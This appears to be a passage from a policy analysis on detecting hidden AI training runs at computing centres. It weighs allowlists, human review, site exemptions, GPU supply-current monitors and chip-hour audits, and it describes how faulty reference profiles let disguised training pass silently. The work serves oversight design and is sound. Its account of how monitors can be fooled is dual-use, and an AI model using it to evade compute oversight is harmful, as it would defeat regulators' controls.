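Adding review to an allowlist is worthwhile only if reviewers dismiss fewer than about 12% of covered runs. Above that, stopping every job that the allowlist doesn't clear gives a better score, even though it stops 121 honest jobs. The table's 30% miss rate comes from the experiment in which people searched images for rare tools. If a missed run counted as much as 20 wrong restrictions instead of five, the limit would fall to about 3%, and the assumed 5% error rate would be too high.

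The combined design is even more sensitive to errors in the allowlist. If the list wrongly admits more than about 2.6% of covered runs, or five of the 198, review alone scores better. Reviewers cannot correct this mistake, because they never see the jobs the allowlist clears. A regulator might still accept a slightly higher rate of wrongful admissions, since the allowlist saves about 240 hours of review a month.

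An experiment on a single GPU suggests that such leaks could be either negligible or severe. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that the GPU drew during declared work and then watched for departures from that pattern. With a complete and honest reference recording, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When the reference left out a declared workload, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. But some faulty references made it miss hidden training without raising any alarm on honest work. The declared work was AI inference, so the detection rate may not hold for simulations. A scientific allowlist that relied on behaviour profiles could still miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

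A regulator can test for silent failure by planting training runs under declarations that the allowlist would normally accept. If about 115 planted runs were all flagged, the regulator would have 95% confidence that the list admits fewer than 2.6% of such runs, by the same formula as for job audits. Kimpson found that a monitor could still flag obvious training after it had stopped detecting disguised training, so the planted runs should include disguised ones. The runs could be short, since the regulator does not need a finished model.

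The ranking also depends on job size. If the centre ignores single-node jobs, wrong flags fall to about 86, and the allowlist leaves only 17 of them. The allowlist alone then scores 17 and the allowlist with review about 50, because the ten runs that reviewers dismiss now outweigh the honest jobs they save. But those 17 jobs are all multi-node simulations, which lose far more computing when they stop. If each counted as five ordinary jobs, the allowlist alone would score 86 and the combined design about 54, which would restore the original order.

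A site exemption comes last in every row of the table because the centre in the base case has 200 covered runs a month. With the original weights, it becomes the best design if the centre has at most one covered run a month, as most scientific centres would under a rule limited to frontier developers. But if a site hid one enormous run every ten years, and that run did as much harm as 10,000 wrong restrictions, the exemption's harm would average 83 wrong restrictions a month, far more than that of an allowlist with review.

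Chip-hour audits could greatly reduce that cost. A hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on half of a 10,000-chip machine would take about 19 months. If auditors checked five randomly chosen chip-hours from the first month, there would be a 97% chance that at least one belonged to the run. Auditors who could recognise the training would therefore probably find it more than a year before it finished.
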